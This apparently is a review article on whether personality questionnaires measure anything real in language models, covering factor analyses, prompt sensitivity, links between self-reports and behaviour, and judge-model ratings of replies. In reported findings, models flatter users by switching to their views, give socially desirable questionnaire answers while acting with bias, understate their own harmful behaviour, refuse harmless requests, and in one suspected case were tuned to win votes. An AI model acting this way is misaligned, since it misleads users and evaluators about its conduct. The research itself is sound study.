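An item's loading on a factor shows how strongly the item reflects that factor. If answers and factors are standardised and the factors are independent, the loading can be read as the correlation between the item and the factor. In a Big Five test, every extraversion item should have a high loading on the same factor and loadings near zero on the other four. Reverse-worded items should have loadings with the opposite sign. People's answers to the BFI-2, a 60-item update of the BFI, roughly follow this pattern.

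Sühr and colleagues gave the BFI-2 to their three models with 100 short personas, such as somebody who loves to hike, because without personas the models gave almost the same answers every time. No model's answers sorted the items cleanly into five groups. GPT-4 showed some separation between ordinary and reverse-worded items, and the other two showed less.

The team then used confirmatory factor analysis, which tests how well the answers fit a structure chosen in advance. One measure of fit, the comparative fit index, should be at least 0.95. For the five-trait structure, it was at most 0.58 for any model and only 0.71 for people, who had taken the 50-item questionnaire. The contrast was clearer when the team divided each trait into three narrower ones, for example extraversion into sociability, assertiveness and energy. The index was then 0.90 for people and 0.55 for GPT-4. When the team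 added a factor for acquiescence, the fit for people became acceptable or nearly so, but the calculation produced no solution for any of the models.

This problem did not show up in alpha. Llama 2 had an average alpha of 0.94 when it could see its earlier answers, but a fit index of only 0.49 for the assumption that each trait's items reflect a single factor. Alpha can be interpreted as reliability only if that assumption roughly holds.

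These results are the basis for the finding that the BFI-2 lacks measurement invariance between people and models. If it were invariant, a person and a model with the same level of sociability would be equally likely to agree with "I feel comfortable around people". In symbols, the distribution of answers must satisfy

F(answers | trait, group) = F(answers | trait)

To test whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in different groups, psychologists check first whether the loadings match, then whether people with the same level of the trait give the same average answers, and then whether the amount of error matches. These checks make sense only if the questionnaire's factor structure fits each group separately. It didn't fit the language models, so Sühr and colleagues could not carry them out.

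One hundred personas are a small sample for a 60-item test. The missing structure could also partly reflect the personas' lack of detail, since a love of hiking is weak evidence of whether someone is anxious or organised. Serapio-García and colleagues saw stronger signs of five factors in larger, instruction-tuned models, although overlapping profiles weakened that analysis. But *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that another team also found arbitrary factors that did not match the human ones. Zierahn and colleagues compared models rather than personas and still found that four of the five traits merged. A tendency to give flattering answers could cause this, since a model that picks the desirable answer for one trait would do so for the others.

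### Changing the order, wording or language

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, tested whether scores stay stable under changes that should not affect them. Their framework, PERSIST, includes the BFI and a questionnaire on narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They put the questions in 250 random orders and wrote 100 rewordings of each one. For these tests they turned off the randomness in the models' choice of words, so that any variation in scores came from the new order or wording.

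Larger models were more consistent, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The study mainly measured this variation for single questions. A BFI trait score averages the answers to at least eight questions, so if those answers varied independently, a standard deviation of 0.3 per question would shrink to about 0.1 for the trait. That is small compared with the differences between people, but enough to reorder two models with similar scores. The larger models may look more consistent because their answers lie near the ends of the scale, where there is less room to vary.

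Question order mattered only when the model could see its earlier questions and answers, so asking each question separately, as Serapio-García and colleagues did, avoids the problem. Rewording is harder to deal with because no single wording is the right one, and in the four models with more than 50 billion weights, it caused more variation than reordering alone.

Changing the language can move scores further. In a study published in *Royal Society Open Science* in September 2026, ChatGPT-4o's average openness was 4.74 in English and 4.03 in Chinese, while DeepSeek-V3 scored higher in Chinese. ChatGPT-4o's 0.71-point gap is larger than the standard deviation of openness among people, which is 0.66 on the original BFI. According to PCWPlus.hu's *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the researchers gave the BFI-2 to five chatbots and repeated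 every test 30 times. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The two models' scores moved in opposite directions on the Chinese translation, so the translation did not simply attract lower answers, and adding the same constant to both models' scores would not correct for it. The models may behave differently in the two languages, or the items may work differently for each model, and the scores do not show which. *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* recommends treating language as an experimental condition and reporting the uncertainty for each language separately. A claim that one chatbot is more open than another should at least name the language of the test.

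### Can better tests remove the bias?

Psychologists have known about these habits for decades and have ways to correct them. The simplest is to use equal numbers of ordinary and reverse-worded items, so that a bias that raises every answer by the same amount cancels out of the total. The bias still reduces the agreement between items, so a low alpha on a balanced test can make the total look less reliable than it is. But balancing can't create trait differences where there are none, and in the sample tested by Meyer and colleagues, traits accounted for only 10–19% of the variation between models. Even that share may include flattering answers.

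Another remedy is forced choice, in which the model must choose which of two statements describes it better, such as "I am talkative" or "I am organised", so it cannot agree with both. In a test of six models that included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, forced choice separated the models better than rating scales did, and the randomness setting affected the results less. Larger differences between models aren't necessarily more accurate, though. A model might choose whichever statement comes first, so the researcher has to swap the order, and it might choose the more flattering one, so the two statements need to be equally desirable. Forced choice mainly shows which traits are strongest within a model, and is less suited to showing whether one model is more talkative than another.

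Changing the prompt has not reliably made models' answers more consistent. When Tosato and colleagues had models reason before answering, their answers to the same question generally varied more. Rewriting items to suit language models, such as changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", left the variation about the same. Detailed personas reduced it in some cases and increased it in others.

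Meyer and colleagues found that reversing the answer scale for every item did not solve the problem. They suggest reversing it for only half the items, which might separate trait from bias without any rewording, but nobody had tested this when they wrote. They also describe a newer method that replaces the questionnaire with judgements about more than 100,000 words. Statistical models then separate each language model's reactions to particular words from the answers that most models share and from its own tendency to answer towards one end of the scale.

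By contrast, *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) concludes that models have coherent and relatively stable profiles, and that their scores are more stable for personality traits than for psychological symptoms. It also acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns in language, and that comparing the scores with behaviour outside the questionnaire could strengthen the interpretation.

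## Do questionnaire scores predict what a model does?

An agreeableness score with criterion validity should help predict whether a model will back down when a user contradicts it. Several teams have tested such predictions by giving models both a questionnaire and a task.

### How well questionnaires predict behaviour in people

Even in people, personality scores predict particular actions poorly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which correlations between a broad trait and a specific behaviour rarely exceed 0.20. At 0.20, the trait accounts for only 4% (0.20 squared) of the variation in that behaviour between people. Extraverts talk more on average, but whether an extravert speaks up in a particular meeting also depends on the subject and who else is there.

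People's stated intentions predict their behaviour better than their personality scores do. Intentions correlate at about 0.47 with the behaviour in question, which accounts for 22% of the variation. For example, whether somebody intends to go running this week is a better predictor of whether they will than their conscientiousness score. A language model's questionnaire scores could therefore be as good as a person's and still only weakly predict what it does on any one task.

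### Broad traits and behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 instruction-tuned models with the BFI and a questionnaire about self-regulation, the ability to control impulses and pursue goals. The models ranged from Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Each model then did four tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

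| Task | What the model did | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Chose how many of 32 cards to turn over, when some carried penalties | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Matched terms for two social groups with contrasting words, such as "good" and "bad" | How far the matches followed stereotypes |
| Honesty | Answered factual questions and rated its confidence, then rated it again on review | Whether confidence matched accuracy, and whether the two ratings agreed |
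| Sycophancy | Answered a moral dilemma, then answered again after reading a user's opposing view | How often it switched to the user's view |

For most links between traits and tasks, the expected direction came from research on people. For example, agreeable people are more likely to conform, so a model that scores high on agreeableness should switch its answers more often. Only about 24% of the links were statistically significant, and 52% of those ran in the expected direction, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

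No trait had the right direction clearly more often than chance, with agreeableness at 62% and neuroticism at 45%. Of the 12 models, only Qwen3 235B, at 82%, was clearly above chance, while GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 64%. One such result among 12 models could easily be luck.

The researchers also prompted the models to adopt personas. An agreeable persona greatly raised self-reported agreeableness but had little or no consistent effect on sycophancy. A self-regulated persona raised self-regulation scores but did not reliably change risk-taking.

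The persona result is stronger evidence than the 52% figure. Han and colleagues calculated that figure by analysing each model separately, using 27 runs that included repeats and varied the opening instructions and randomness setting. Their analysis tests whether GPT-4o takes more risks in runs where it calls itself more extraverted, not whether more extraverted models take more risks. The differences between runs may be mostly noise, which couldn't predict behaviour even if lasting differences between models could. When Kocielnik and colleagues later compared a model's Big Five scores from two conversations with the same settings, the correlation was 0.01 for openness and at most 0.10 for any trait.

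### Asking about one intended behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues, a team including most of the earlier study's researchers, suspected that the Big Five were too broad to predict what a model does. They turned to the psychologist Icek Ajzen's 1991 Theory of Planned Behavior. The theory predicts behaviour from a person's intention to do something, which depends on their attitude to it, the social pressure they feel and how much control they think they have. Questionnaires based on the theory name a specific action and context. A Big Five item might be about being a cautious person, while the corresponding intention item is about turning over cards carefully in a particular card game.

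The researchers tested 11 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1, on the same four tasks. For each task, a model rated its attitude and intentions towards two contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains. Without telling the model to follow either policy, the researchers then scored how closely its behaviour matched the one it had just rated. Two policies and 27 combinations of settings gave about 54 observations per model and task.

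When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation between scores and behaviour averaged 0.40 across the three tasks in which behaviour is voluntary (risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty). That is close to the human figure of 0.47. Big Five scores predicted behaviour far less well. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were statistically significant, fewer than the roughly 4 expected by chance, and only 1 of the 3 was in the expected direction.

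The link was much weaker for some tasks when the questionnaire and the task were in separate conversations. The table shows average correlations between behaviour and stated intention, or attitude in the case of honesty.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Separate conversations, with personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | 0.09 |
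| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | −0.63 |

The models' correlation of 0.40 is not closely comparable with the 0.47 for people. The human figure measures whether people with stronger intentions act on them more than other people do. For honesty, sycophancy and implicit bias, the models' observations form two clusters, one for each policy, so the correlation mainly reflects whether a model's behaviour fitted the policy it had endorsed more strongly. This is closer to having one data point per model than 54 separate observations. The card game was the only task in which answers and behaviour also varied together within each policy.

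The negative correlations for implicit bias also need care, because the scoring could produce them even if a model's behaviour never changed. Suppose a model makes the same stereotyped matches whichever policy it has rated. Its behaviour will fit the "fast and intuitive" policy well and the "unbiased" policy badly, so if it endorses the unbiased policy more strongly, the correlation will be negative. The team compares the negative correlations to people who try hard to suppress a prejudice and end up showing more of it. When they instead compared the change in a model's answers between the two policies with the change in its raw bias score, the correlation was slightly positive, at 0.16.

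### Why a shared conversation can mislead

A language model bases each reply on all the text in the conversation so far. If the conversation begins with a questionnaire, the items and the model's own answers can influence what it does next, an effect psychologists call priming. A correlation between questionnaire scores and later behaviour in the same conversation could therefore come from priming or from a disposition, meaning a tendency the model would show without the questionnaire.

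The sycophancy task shows how strongly a questionnaire can prime a model. With no questionnaire in the conversation, the models switched to the user's view in 55% of dilemmas. The rate was 43% after they rated a policy of deferring when uncertain, and about 0% after they rated a policy of independent judgement. A safety tester who asked a model about its independence and then tested it in the same chat could therefore approve a model that switches to the user's view more than half the time in ordinary use.

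The card game followed a similar pattern. The models turned over an average of 8.1 cards after rating the cautious policy, 18.9 after rating the gain-seeking one and 8.9 with no questionnaire. Even the BFI, which mentions neither task, raised the average to 13.2 cards and cut the rate of sycophantic switching to 17% when the models completed it first.

Separate conversations remove this influence and are closer to ordinary use, since people rarely give a chatbot a questionnaire before asking it for help. When the team pooled the tasks, only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive correlation. The average of 0.53 for honesty also came mainly from a few models. Three had correlations between 0.86 and 0.97, and seven were at 0.15 or below.

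The models' behaviour changed more than their descriptions of themselves did. For sycophancy, their questionnaire answers correlated at 0.59 between the two arrangements, while their behaviour correlated at −0.02.

The team then tried 30 personas, such as a former Olympic discus thrower and a bus driver who dislikes gossipy politicians. The personas made questionnaire scores more repeatable but did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it. They also allowed a fairer test of openness, a broad trait, because its scores correlated at 0.61 between conversations instead of 0.01. Within a shared conversation, openness correlated at 0.21 with risk-taking, which matches the human benchmark, but at −0.08 with honesty and 0.09 with lower bias.

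Comparisons between models gave mixed results. Models that scored higher on neuroticism took fewer risks, as theory predicts, but models that scored higher on openness showed more implicit bias, where theory predicts less. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that self-reports could still help people choose between models, but eleven models are too few to settle that.

### Ordinary requests

*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) used 104 real queries from chatbot logs and advice columns, which are closer to ordinary chatbot use than psychologists' card games are. Each query had five possible responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each response was to their own thinking. The researchers labelled a response agreeable if people who scored high on agreeableness tended to give it high ratings.

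The team did not ask the models to write anything. Instead, it calculated how probable each of the prepared responses was as a reply from each of eight open models. The score for a trait was

score = average, over queries, of the average log probability of the responses labelled with that trait

The logarithm turns very small probabilities into manageable numbers without changing their order. A model that is more likely to produce the agreeable responses gets a higher agreeableness score.

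The researchers ranked the five traits within each model by these probability-based scores, then compared that ranking with those from two versions of the BFI. The two BFI rankings correlated with each other at 0.77 on average, but with the probability ranking at only 0.26 and 0.11. For ten personal values, such as benevolence and power, two questionnaires correlated at 0.74 with each other and at about 0.3 with the probabilities.

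Ranking only five traits gives a coarse measure, and values for individual models ranged from −0.80 to 0.90. The calculation also favours short responses, because each extra word makes a text less probable, whatever trait it expresses. But the gap remained when the team corrected for length. People's questionnaire profiles did predict which responses they identified with, so the responses could have revealed a link.

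The models may have treated the questionnaires differently because their purpose was obvious. Song and colleagues asked the models which trait or value each item measured and scored their answers from 0 to 1, with penalties for wrong and missed matches. The averages were between 0.69 and 0.83 for questionnaire items, but 0.09 for the everyday responses. The trait is easier to recognise in an item about having a forgiving nature, which is close to a definition of agreeableness, than in a question about bringing a girlfriend to a weekly cinema trip with a friend.

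The team then rewrote the items to disguise their purpose. "Is talkative", for example, became a description of somebody who keeps a conversation going when everyone else has run out of things to say. The trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's answers on the original BFI, but only 24% after the rewriting. This fall could mean that the new items are worse measures of the traits, or that obvious wording had made the models look more consistent than they were. The new items agreed more closely with the probability scores, which favours the second explanation.

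Obvious wording is an even bigger problem for questions about prejudice. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* compared 17 models' answers to tests of sexism, racism and morality with their behaviour in realistic tasks. To measure sexism, the researchers had the models write reference letters for men and women, then counted stereotyped words. To measure racism, they had the models recommend neighbourhoods to Black and white users moving to American cities, then checked whether the models sent white users to better-off areas. To measure morality, they had the models give advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague.

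Scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another much as they do in people (0.47 between sexism and racism, for example), which shows convergent validity, but only among self-reports. The scores correlated weakly with behaviour at best, and for sexism and racism the correlations were negative. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash got a low sexism score but filled its letters for women with praise for their warmth. A company that chose the model with the least prejudiced answers could have got one of the more biased models for these tasks.

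The likely reason is that a statement such as "Women are too easily offended" resembles statements developers train models to reject, while a request for a reference letter does not. But the study used only one task for each construct, and counting stereotyped words measures only part of sexism.

### Items written for language models

All these questionnaires except the intention items measure traits or attitudes that psychologists identified in people. Contreras instead wrote 300 items about things chatbots are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests and adding disclaimers, and gave them to 25 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Factor analysis of the answers produced five traits with alphas of at least 0.93: responsiveness (adapting to the user and engaging with the request), deference (keeping to the task and withholding judgement), boldness (being original and opinionated),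 guardedness (caution about ambiguous requests) and verbosity (adding preambles, disclaimers and offers of further help).

Each model also answered 20 ordinary prompts five times, which gave 2,500 replies. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of these for the same five traits. To measure the ratings' reliability, Contreras repeatedly split them into two random halves and checked how well the halves agreed about the models.

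| Trait | Correlation between self-report and human ratings | Reliability of human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.62 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.31 |

Unreliable ratings limit how high a correlation can go. If the self-reports contained no random error,

highest expected correlation = √(reliability of the ratings)

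The ratings limit the correlation for verbosity to √0.31, or about 0.56, so the observed 0.40 is 71% of the maximum. For guardedness the limit is 0.79, but the observed correlation was slightly negative. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

The average correlation was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18, which only just excludes the human benchmark of 0.20 for broad traits. But that benchmark is for predicting single behaviours. Prediction should have been easier here, because Contreras asked models about the same tendencies that people then rated over many replies. The results for single traits are less certain. The interval for verbosity runs from −0.18 to 0.70, and Contreras estimates that confirming a correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models. The verbosity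 result is also odd, because self-reported verbosity had a correlation of only 0.12 with the number of words a model wrote.

Three judge models also rated the replies. Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with their ratings and at 0.18 with people's ratings. Checking the questionnaire only against judge models would have suggested that its responsiveness part worked.

### Scenarios tested on people first

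A task's results can also differ from questionnaire scores because the task doesn't measure the trait. Psychologists may link agreeableness to conformity, but changing one's mind about a moral dilemma could also reflect doubt or a good argument. Yang, Miao and colleagues (2026) therefore tested the scenarios for *ActTraitBench* on people. They kept 11 in which people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire scores for the relevant part of a Big Five trait. Those correlations ranged from 0.21 to 0.54, in samples of 47 or 94 people.

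In each scenario, the respondent chooses a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to give somebody, and then explains the choice. GPT-5.4 converted the choice and explanation into a trait score from 1 to 5, and the researchers adjusted the scores to match the human distribution. They compared 14 models' behaviour with their self-reports using

gap = average, over traits and runs, of (self-report score − behaviour score)²

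The gap between self-report and behaviour was 0.445 for people, and larger for 11 of the 14 models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was close to the human figure at 0.505, Gemini 3.1 Pro was at 1.834, and MiniMax-M2.5 had the largest gap at 2.170. In 13 models, behaviour suggested more neuroticism than the self-report did. GLM-5's self-reported neuroticism was 1.08, almost the lowest possible score, but its decisions scored 3.39. This difference accounts for about 60% of its total gap.

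A small gap doesn't show that a self-report is informative. The smallest gap, 0.189, was for a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion weights that scored mostly near the middle of the scale on both measures. When a self-report is extreme, part of a large gap is expected. If questionnaire and behaviour correlate at 0.3, a person two standard deviations below average on the questionnaire should be only 0.6 standard deviations below average in behaviour. But this can't fully explain GLM-5's result, because its behaviour score was above the human average of 2.89.

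The published averages can also show whether models that report more of a trait display more of it. Across the 14 models, the correlation between reported and displayed levels is 0.45 for conscientiousness, −0.42 for neuroticism and between −0.17 and 0.08 for the other three traits. The five correlations average about zero, and with so few models, none is reliably different from zero.

Personas had more effect in the study by Yang and colleagues than in the one by Han and colleagues. Yang and colleagues told each model to adopt a high level of a trait, equivalent to a score of 4, or a low level, equivalent to 2. In 12 of the 14 models, behaviour missed these targets by more than self-reports did. But a model that behaved the same way under both personas, at any level between 2 and 4, would miss by 1.0 on average, and all but one of the models missed by less than 0.8. Their behaviour moved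 towards the persona, though usually not as far as their self-reports did. Personas may have affected behaviour more in these scenarios than in the sycophancy and risk tasks because the researchers chose the scenarios to reflect particular traits.

### The instrument, the setting or the trait

There are three main explanations for the weak link between models' self-reports and their behaviour. The questionnaires may be unsuitable because their items are too broad or too specific to humans. The same model may behave differently when it answers a questionnaire than when it performs a task. Or the model may have no stable trait to measure.

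Broad human traits are a poor choice for predicting specific behaviour, but replacing them is not enough. The intention items predicted behaviour better than the Big Five, but in separate conversations they worked only for honesty, and mainly in three models. Contreras's items were designed for language models and still failed for at least four of his five traits.

The evidence that the setting matters is more direct, because researchers changed it and the results changed. Questionnaire scores were no longer linked to sycophancy when the questionnaire was moved out of the conversation, and disguising the items made the models' answers less consistent. Behaviour also fits a self-description better when that description is in the model's context. Yang and colleagues narrowed the gap between the two in 12 of 13 models by having each model state its personality, identify which traits the situation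 involved and plan a matching action before deciding. In a comparison on seven models, just reminding the model of its persona achieved most of the same improvement.

To find out whether a trait is stable, researchers have to measure the behaviour more than once, without relying on self-report. Contreras did this for guardedness. The two halves of the human ratings agreed reasonably well about which models were cautious, and the ratings from people and judge models correlated at 0.63. Observers could therefore detect differences in caution between the models that the models' self-reports did not reflect. It is less clear whether sycophancy is stable. The correlation of −0.02 between the two arrangements does not show that the behaviour is random, because a model's rate of switching could be steady in ordinary use and still change sharply after a questionnaire.

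A model could also have stable habits without being able to report them. *AgentHabit* (2026) recorded how 14 models carried out everyday tasks, then asked each model to pick from a list what it usually does in a given situation, such as when it cannot meet all of a user's requirements. The models correctly picked their most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, compared with 33.3% for random guessing.

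Even that modest success may not be self-knowledge. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. The models' answers to the same questions about capable AI agents in general were just as accurate, and other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour at least as well as its own did. The largest models were no better at predicting themselves in particular. When asked about themselves, models also understated harmful behaviour.

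A model's self-description can be accurate in many ways and still be useless for comparing models if it mostly describes AI assistants in general. For example, every model could correctly describe itself as usually polite and wordy, but this wouldn't help a buyer work out which one is wordier.

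## Is it better to judge personality from what a model writes?

A buyer who wants to know which of two chatbots is wordier can send both the same requests and compare the replies. Judge models can rate the replies for traits that are harder to count, such as warmth or confidence. These ratings depend on an observer's impression rather than on how the chatbot describes itself. Sometimes that impression is what matters, because a chatbot that users find cold has a problem whatever its questionnaire score. But the impression is weaker evidence of how the chatbot will act, since a chatbot can sound frank and still give way whenever a user objects.

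### From pairs of replies to a trait score

*Feedback Forensics* defines a personality trait as any characteristic that distinguishes one model's replies from another's and isn't usually considered a capability. This definition covers bold text and long answers as well as politeness and humour.

The toolkit takes pairs of replies to the same prompt and gives each pair up to three kinds of label. The first records which reply a person preferred, if one was asked. The second records which reply came from the model under study. For the third, an AI annotator (Gemini 2.5 Flash in the main experiments) goes through 40 traits and, for each one, picks the reply that shows more of it or decides that the trait doesn't distinguish the two.

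Comparing the trait labels with people's preferences shows which traits people reward. Comparing them with the labels for the model shows which traits it displays more than its rivals do. Both comparisons use the same measure:

relevance = pairs in which one reply shows more of the trait / all pairs

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

strength = κ × relevance

The second quantity is Cohen's kappa, which measures how much two sets of labels agree beyond chance. The toolkit randomises the order of the replies and sets chance agreement at 0.5, so kappa is twice the observed agreement minus 1. Suppose the annotator finds a difference in politeness in 600 of 1,000 pairs, and people prefer the more polite reply in 420 of those 600, or 70%. Kappa is then 0.40, relevance is 0.60 and strength is 0.24. A negative strength would mean that people tended to prefer the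 less polite reply.

### What voters reward on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where users compare replies from two models and vote for the better one. Its leaderboard ranks models by these votes, which don't record why a user preferred a reply. *Feedback Forensics* analysed 10,000 English conversations from the summer of 2024. The table gives some of the results.

| Trait of the reply | Relevance | Kappa | Strength |
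|---|---|---|---|
| More structured formatting | 0.71 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| More verbose | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| More factually correct | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| More confident | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| More humorous | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.02 |
| More offensive | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| More avoidant in tone | 0.11 | −0.66 | −0.07 |
| More concise | 0.47 | −0.20 | −0.09 |

Voters chose the more structured reply in about 62% of the pairs that differed in structure. They chose the more humorous reply in about 69% of the pairs that differed in humour, but only one pair in 20 did, so humour had little influence on the leaderboard. The result for offensive replies comes from about 1% of the pairs and may not apply elsewhere. In MultiPref, another set of human preferences, the kappa for offensiveness was −0.70.

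Preferences also depended on the task. Voters favoured concise replies when they wanted help with professional emails (a strength of 0.10) and disfavoured them when they wanted songs (−0.12). An average over all prompts would hide this difference.

These figures show which qualities correlate with votes, but those qualities may not have caused the votes. Gemini, the annotator, tended to label the same replies as more structured, verbose, confident and factually correct. Voters may have wanted accurate answers, which happened to be well formatted. Or Gemini may have wrongly labelled answers as accurate because they were long and tidy.

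### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, while a different, experimental version competed on Chatbot Arena. Users noticed that the two behaved differently. *Feedback Forensics* gave the public version the prompts that the Arena version had already answered, then compared the replies. The Arena version was more verbose (a strength of 0.97), used more bold and italic text (0.96) and was more enthusiastic (0.95). The 0.95 for enthusiasm means that the annotator judged the Arena version more enthusiastic in at least 95% of the pairs of replies.

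The comparison confirmed a difference that a knowledge test could have missed. It also fits the suspicion that Meta tuned the Arena version to win votes, since voters tended to reward length and formatting. But enthusiasm had a strength of only 0.03 among Arena voters.

It is less clear whether the annotator detected several separate traits. The Arena version's replies were almost always longer, more enthusiastic and more heavily formatted, so an annotator that called the longer reply "more enthusiastic" would have produced nearly the same score. Testing whether the annotator can tell enthusiasm from length would require long, flat replies and short, excited ones.

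In a small check of the AI annotator, one of the toolkit's developers labelled 100 pairs of replies for ten traits without seeing the AI's choices. When the developer and the AI both considered a trait relevant, they picked the same reply 86% of the time on average, compared with 50% expected by chance. Agreement was 90% for verbosity, 80% for confidence and 61% for factual correctness. The ten traits did not include enthusiasm or humour.

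### What a score of 100 means

All these strengths are relative to a reference model. When the toolkit compared six models with GPT-4o on 500 prompts, GPT-5 scored −0.21 for verbosity and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.70. Both scores would have been lower against a wordier reference model.

A scale from 0 to 100 can make such a score look absolute. One common way to produce the scale is

score = 100 × (model's rating − lowest rating) / (highest rating − lowest rating)

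Suppose judges give three models average warmth ratings of 3.0, 3.4 and 3.8 out of 5, which are then rescaled to 0, 50 and 100. Adding a fourth model with a rating of 4.6 would lower the third model's score from 100 to 50, even though its replies haven't changed. On a fixed scale, 100 would represent a standard set in advance, such as the top rating from every judge.

This matters for AA-PersonalityBench, a personality test released in October 2026 by Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models. The company's general methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*, doesn't list the test, so it doesn't show whether a score of 100 means the highest result among the models tested or a fixed standard, or whether people checked the ratings. Without those details, a buyer can't interpret a model's score or compare it with one from a later edition.

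### Offering a model two traits

In Krishna and colleagues' hidden-choice method, a model adopts one of two traits without saying which, and a judge infers its choice. The results give each model its own Elo ranking of traits. The method and its list of 144 traits come from Open Character Training, an earlier project on shaping chatbots' personalities.

The nine models had similar preferences. The correlation between two models' rankings averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.91. The models agreed most about traits near the top, such as "structured", largely agreed about those near the bottom, and differed most over those in the middle, such as "poetic" and "playful".

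The ranking measures which traits a model prefers when told to choose, not how strongly it shows them without that instruction. Every model ranked "sycophantic" among its 15 least preferred traits, but this is weak evidence that the models don't flatter people. The prompt names the trait, so a model can avoid an unattractive label, as it can on a questionnaire.

The ranking also depends on the judge's ability to recognise the choice. If a model really picks the first of two traits with probability p, and the judge identifies its choice with accuracy a, then

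share of wins recorded for the first trait = a × p + (1 − a) × (1 − p)

A judge's errors can make a model's preference look weaker than it is. Suppose a model picks "structured" over "poetic" 90% of the time. A judge that is right 90% of the time records an 82% win rate, equivalent to an Elo gap of about 263 points. For the same model, a judge that is right 60% of the time records a 58% win rate, a gap of only 56 points.

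Guessing by the judge could affect one of the study's main findings. Krishna and colleagues describe models from xAI, Alibaba and Mistral as more creative because their ratings for traits such as "poetic" are closer to the neutral value of 1000. Models that were more creative by this measure also tended to have ratings bunched around 1000, with a correlation of 0.87. Replies whose traits are hard to recognise would produce the same pattern, because guessing pulls the rating for every trait towards 1000. One way to separate the two explanations is to assign each model a trait and count how often the judge recognises it.

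### How users see a chatbot

People who have used a chatbot can also rate its personality. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLM “Self-report”?*, built 500 chatbots from GPT-4o, each with a prompt that set one Big Five trait very high or very low. The chatbots conducted job interviews, helped with public-service problems, offered emotional support, planned trips or taught a subject. Each of 500 people used one chatbot, then rated its personality on a 15-item questionnaire. The chatbots also answered three questionnaires about their own personalities.

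The three self-reports agreed closely, with correlations of about 0.85. The table compares their average with users' ratings.

| Trait | All tasks | Lowest task | Highest task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.58 | 0.54 (job interview) | 0.60 (travel planning) |
| Neuroticism | 0.33 | 0.13 (emotional support) | 0.49 (travel planning) |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | −0.03 (emotional support) | 0.44 (public service) |
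| Openness | 0.23 | 0.14 (teaching) | 0.33 (travel planning) |
| Extraversion | 0.20 | 0.03 (emotional support) | 0.40 (public service) |

The ratings may account for part of the weak correlation. Only one person rated each chatbot, so the scores include that person's tastes and mood. If such ratings had a reliability of 0.30, even a perfect self-report could be expected to correlate with them at only about 0.55. Also, for each trait, only a fifth of the chatbots had a prompt about it, which left less variation for users to notice in the rest.

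Users also didn't notice some of the personality differences that the prompts asked for. In the emotional support task, chatbots told to be highly agreeable averaged 4.50 out of 5 for agreeableness, and those told to be the opposite averaged 1.87. But chatbots told to be highly conscientious averaged 3.93 for conscientiousness, and those told to be the opposite averaged 3.97. Each average comes from only ten chatbots, but a conversation about a failed exam may give a chatbot little chance to show whether it is organised. A test based on replies needs prompts that bring out the trait being measured.

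Zou and colleagues also asked users to rate the quality of their experience. In travel planning, these ratings correlated at 0.76 with how conscientious the chatbot seemed and at 0.71 with how agreeable it seemed. No self-report score correlated more strongly than 0.17, in either direction, with users' experience in any task. The comparison favours the users' personality ratings because the same person rated both the personality and the experience, and somebody who liked their itinerary might have given high marks for both.

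### Do judge models agree with people?

Contreras directly compared self-reports with judge models. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated the 2,500 replies from his 25 models, except replies from their own company's models. Their ratings correlated with people's at 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for the models' self-reports. The last column shows the highest correlation to expect if the judges' ratings had no random error, given the noise in the human ratings.

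| Trait | Correlation between judges and people | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Deference | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| Guardedness | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Boldness | 0.55 | 0.71 |
| Verbosity | 0.53 | 0.56 |

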